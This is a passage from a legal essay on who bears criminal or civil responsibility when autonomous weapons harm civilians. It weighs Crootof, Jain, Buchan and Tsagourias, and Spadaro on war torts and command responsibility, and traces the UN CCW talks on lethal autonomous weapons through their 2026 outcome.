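Crootof's best precedent is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof infers that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame, and that a separate category of war torts would make paying easier. The case supports the first inference fairly well. It is weaker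 evidence that states would agree in advance to strict liability, because the settlement took eight years and followed a lawsuit that the United States resisted.

Jain and Crootof are closer than this contrast might suggest. Jain expects criminal and civil responsibility to overlap, and Crootof accepts that the same act can be both a war crime and a war tort. They differ mainly in emphasis. Jain traces responsibility through the various people who build, authorise and use the weapon, while Crootof holds the state civilly liable whether or not any of those people did something wrong.

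How many cases count as hard in Crootof's sense depends on the meaning of recklessness, which is unsettled. An officer who knows that the weapon errs once in 200 attacks has foreseen the danger in general terms. On a broad definition that officer might be reckless, which would make the destroyed bus an easy case. At the ICC, the gap is larger than Crootof's argument implies. Crootof treats recklessness as generally sufficient for a war crime, but on the strict reading of Article 30, even an officer who plainly foresaw the risk and ignored it could escape conviction as a perpetrator.

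## 2017 to 2026: objections, rival proposals and the law today

The strictness of Article 30 led Buchan and Tsagourias, two lawyers at the University of Sheffield, to turn to command responsibility. Their *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) is about software that finds and attacks its own targets. They agree that a commander who releases such a weapon to kill civilians is a perpetrator. But if the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, they argue, the commander neither intends the crime nor knows that it will happen, and recklessness is not enough at the ICC. The commander might still be liable under command responsibility for failing to prevent the crime.

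Their example of a highly autonomous weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that someone smuggled into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, probably on a USB stick. The worm searched the network for particular Siemens controllers and made the uranium centrifuges spin too fast for too long, destroying many of them, while it showed the operators recorded readings from normal operation. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it, much like an officer whose drone has flown out of radio range. Nobody used Stuxnet in an armed conflict, so it raises no question of war crimes.

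### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility developed for relations between people, but argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with a soldier. In their account, soldiers are subordinates because they work within an organised system through which commanders train them, plan operations, supervise and correct mistakes. The system limits soldiers' decisions but leaves them some discretion. An autonomous weapon operates within the same limits, although its commander imposes them by technical means.

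They also distinguish control over the whole system from control over a particular operation. This distinction supports the argument that limits set before launch still count as control after the radio link fails.

Spadaro replies that armies make such decisions about all their weapons. A commander can move a howitzer, replace it or restrict it to certain targets, but no one considers it a subordinate. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the *Bemba* list of signs of control. It is weaker against Buchan and Tsagourias, because their analogy depends on the weapon having some discretion for the commander to limit, which a howitzer lacks.

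Spadaro's better argument is that a weapon cannot take on legal duties as a human subordinate does. A general who delegates authority to a captain must still supervise the captain, but the captain also becomes responsible for using that authority lawfully. Military training likewise relies on soldiers having common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment helps when training fails. The wording of the law also supports Spadaro, because the 1977 protocol refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control.

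Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This perception may explain why people find the analogy with a soldier attractive, but it does not give the weapon legal obligations.

### The missing crime

Command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias try to meet this requirement by distinguishing justifications from excuses. A soldier who kills in self-defence has a justification and has done nothing unlawful, so the commander has no crime to answer for. A soldier with a serious mental disorder may have an excuse, but the killing remains unlawful. The criminal lawyer Chantal Meloni, whom Spadaro cites, thinks the commander can still be responsible for failing to prevent it. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the prohibited act is enough, so a commander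 can be liable if a machine attacks civilians, even though the machine is not to blame.

Spadaro objects that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. A more basic problem is that an excused soldier may have had the mental element and fully intended to shoot civilians. A gunner who honestly mistakes the bus for an armoured carrier needs no excuse, because without meaning to attack civilians the gunner has not committed that crime, and so the commander has no crime to answer for either. If the prohibited act alone were enough for machines, a commander would be liable when a weapon misidentified the bus in dust and low sun, but not when a gunner made the same mistake.

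According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias also suggest that a weapon's operational capabilities could count as intent and knowledge. Spadaro answers that the mental element implies culpability, which only people have. If a court accepted the suggestion anyway, a strongly autonomous weapon that classified the passengers as civilians and attacked them would have something like a guilty mind. A weapon that classified the bus as an armoured carrier would have the equivalent of the gunner's innocent belief. Even this generous reading would therefore cover Sparrow's imaginary aircraft better than the drones armies can build now.

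Making an autonomous weapon a legal person, as the law does with companies, would not enable it to choose between right and wrong, and a fine would have no effect on it. Spadaro notes that American courts can convict a company for what its agents do on its behalf, and can fine it or restrict its business. Those penalties affect the people who own and run the company. German law does not hold companies criminally responsible, on the ground that they cannot choose between right and wrong.

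### Punishing a machine

Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander can meet the duty to repress crimes by reprogramming or deactivating the weapon. Spadaro doubts that this serves any of the usual aims of punishment, which are retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. The doubt seems too strong for the last two, since a deactivated weapon cannot attack again and new software may correct the fault. But neither measure expresses blame or deters other weapons, so both are more like recalling a faulty car than punishing a soldier.

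Spadaro then argues that a superior who can neither punish a machine nor send it for trial lacks effective control over it. This does not quite follow from the ICC's definition, under which the ability to prevent crimes is enough, since an officer with a working abort command can prevent the attack. But Spadaro's conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because even a commander with full control over a machine is not liable under the doctrine if there is no crime.

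### What remains of the doctrine

For Spadaro, command responsibility still applies between people. If an operator uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, the operator's superior can be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. The same applies to a programmer's superior, if a prosecutor can first link the programmer's work to the conflict and convict the programmer of the crime.

This makes the doctrine's lower mental threshold less useful. A military commander need only have had reason to know of the crime, but a subordinate must first have met the requirements of the crime itself. Suppose a brigade commander ignores a test report about the weapon's poor performance at dusk, and the officer who launches it thinks a mistake is merely possible. Under the strict reading of Article 30, the launching officer is not guilty of attacking civilians. There is therefore no subordinate's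 crime for which the brigade commander can be held responsible, however careless it was to ignore the report.

Spadaro thinks a first malfunction may put the operator and the superior on notice. They might then have to stop using the weapon until someone corrects the fault. Such notice is less useful to ICC prosecutors than it seems, because knowing that the weapon has hit one bus does not make an operator virtually certain that it will hit another. It matters more where recklessness is enough, as it can be for a grave breach under the 1977 protocol. There, an operator who sends the same weapon down the same road the next evening could be guilty, and so could a superior who allowed it.

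A rule that makes liability depend on notice gives people a reason to avoid learning about a weapon's faults. A brigade commander who never opens the test report could still be liable under the "should have known" standard, but only if the launching officer committed a crime. That crime is harder to prove if the launching officer hasn't read the report either, because it requires intention or knowledge. Both are therefore better off not reading it, unless a court treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

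Superiors have duties that should make such ignorance harder to maintain. Spadaro derives several from the case law on preventing crimes. Commanders should ensure that operators are trained in how the system works, how it might malfunction and how to shut it down. Commanders should also limit where and when it operates, obtain reports on its attacks, and understand it well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. The separate duty to take precautions in planning an attack requires similar steps, but breaching it is not in itself an international crime.

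### Changing the rule

Spadaro reads Jain and Peter Margulies as proposing to change command responsibility so that it covers some wrongs by machines. States could do this by amending the Rome Statute or adopting a new treaty. They could also revise their military manuals and criminal codes, and customary law might follow.

Spadaro doubts that any of this is necessary or useful. A commander with nominal control over a weapon could become liable whenever it did something unlawful, which would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault. Command responsibility already has a similar problem, since a superior who merely failed to act can be convicted of the same crime as the subordinate who carried it out. Removing the subordinate's guilt would make this problem worse.

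Vuletić's proposed crime of negligent deployment would avoid part of this objection. A court would convict the officer of carelessly launching the weapon, so it would not have to treat the machine as a criminal or the officer as someone who attacked civilians. The crime would also satisfy Jain's concern, in the earlier work on perpetrators, that a conviction should describe what a person did wrong. But it would not answer Crootof's complaint that a negligence rule exposes too many commanders to prosecution. A court would also still need to know what a careful officer would have done with a new weapon.

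James Kraska, another author whom Spadaro cites, prefers a wider idea of command accountability that includes administrative and other non-judicial measures. An army could remove the careless brigade commander from command without proving that anyone committed a war crime. Removal would be a reasonable response to a failure to read a test report, though a weak one to a deliberate killing.

### Whose attack it is

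Gaeta argues that the person who uses the weapon performs the attack, which would make much of this dispute unnecessary. If the strike on the bus is the officer's own act, the weapon is neither a subordinate nor an intermediary, and the officer cannot blame the machine for choosing the target. Spadaro reaches a compatible conclusion by treating the weapon as a tool. Part of Spadaro's research took place within a project that Gaeta led, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

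Both of Jain's doctrines would then apply only between people. A programmer could still commit a crime through an officer who knew nothing of the hidden instructions, and a general could still be liable for an operator's crime. In the ordinary bus case, the prosecutor would not need either doctrine to connect the officer to the strike, but would still have to prove what the officer intended or knew.

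The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that the accountability gap is overstated. Whether it is depends partly on what a human gunner would have done in the machine's place. A gunner who honestly mistook the bus for an armoured carrier might not be a war criminal either, so using a machine would not create the gap. But a gunner who recognised the bus would either have held fire or been guilty of attacking it. If a machine attacks it instead, the passengers die and possibly nobody is guilty. Autonomy therefore adds most to the gap where weapons make mistakes that people would not.

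### The UN talks

States have mainly discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be binding.

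The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, has a section on accountability. Under it, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about the weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and must be able to investigate incidents that may have violated the laws of war. They should also provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

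These provisions rule out blaming the machine as a defence, but they do not determine whether the officer is guilty of a war crime. The draft defines no new crime and leaves individual responsibility to "applicable international law".

Other parts of the draft could matter more at a trial. One provision prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Another calls on states to prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Together they would restrict the emergent autonomy that concerns Jain. An officer who ignored such limits would find it harder to argue that the risk was justified, though a prosecutor at the ICC would still have to prove more than recklessness.

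In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the talks in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the rule against transferring responsibility to machines. It added that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. Spadaro similarly recommends ensuring that a human has enough control to be directly responsible, so that the responsibility of superiors can follow. This approach is more practical than looking for a guilty person after the attack, but it requires states to agree on how much control is enough.

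The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control.

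According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of these omissions bear directly on criminal responsibility, because investigators need to reconstruct why the weapon fired to find out who was at fault for the bus. The explanation may lie in choices the weapon's designers made years earlier.

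Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's voting members. Before the review conference in November, seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting such negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the proposed text was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text only called for states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states agreed to elaborate a possible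 accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

This setback matters less for individual criminal responsibility than for the campaign to restrict the weapons. Even a binding treaty based on the December draft would have left the definitions of war crimes and the mental element largely unchanged, though it would have given courts clearer standards for judging a commander's precautions. The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 links the human role in using force to responsibility and accountability, but a preamble cannot supply those standards.

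Activists cited by ABC News say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. If one of them destroys a bus before states agree on anything more, prosecutors will have to work with existing crimes and modes of liability.
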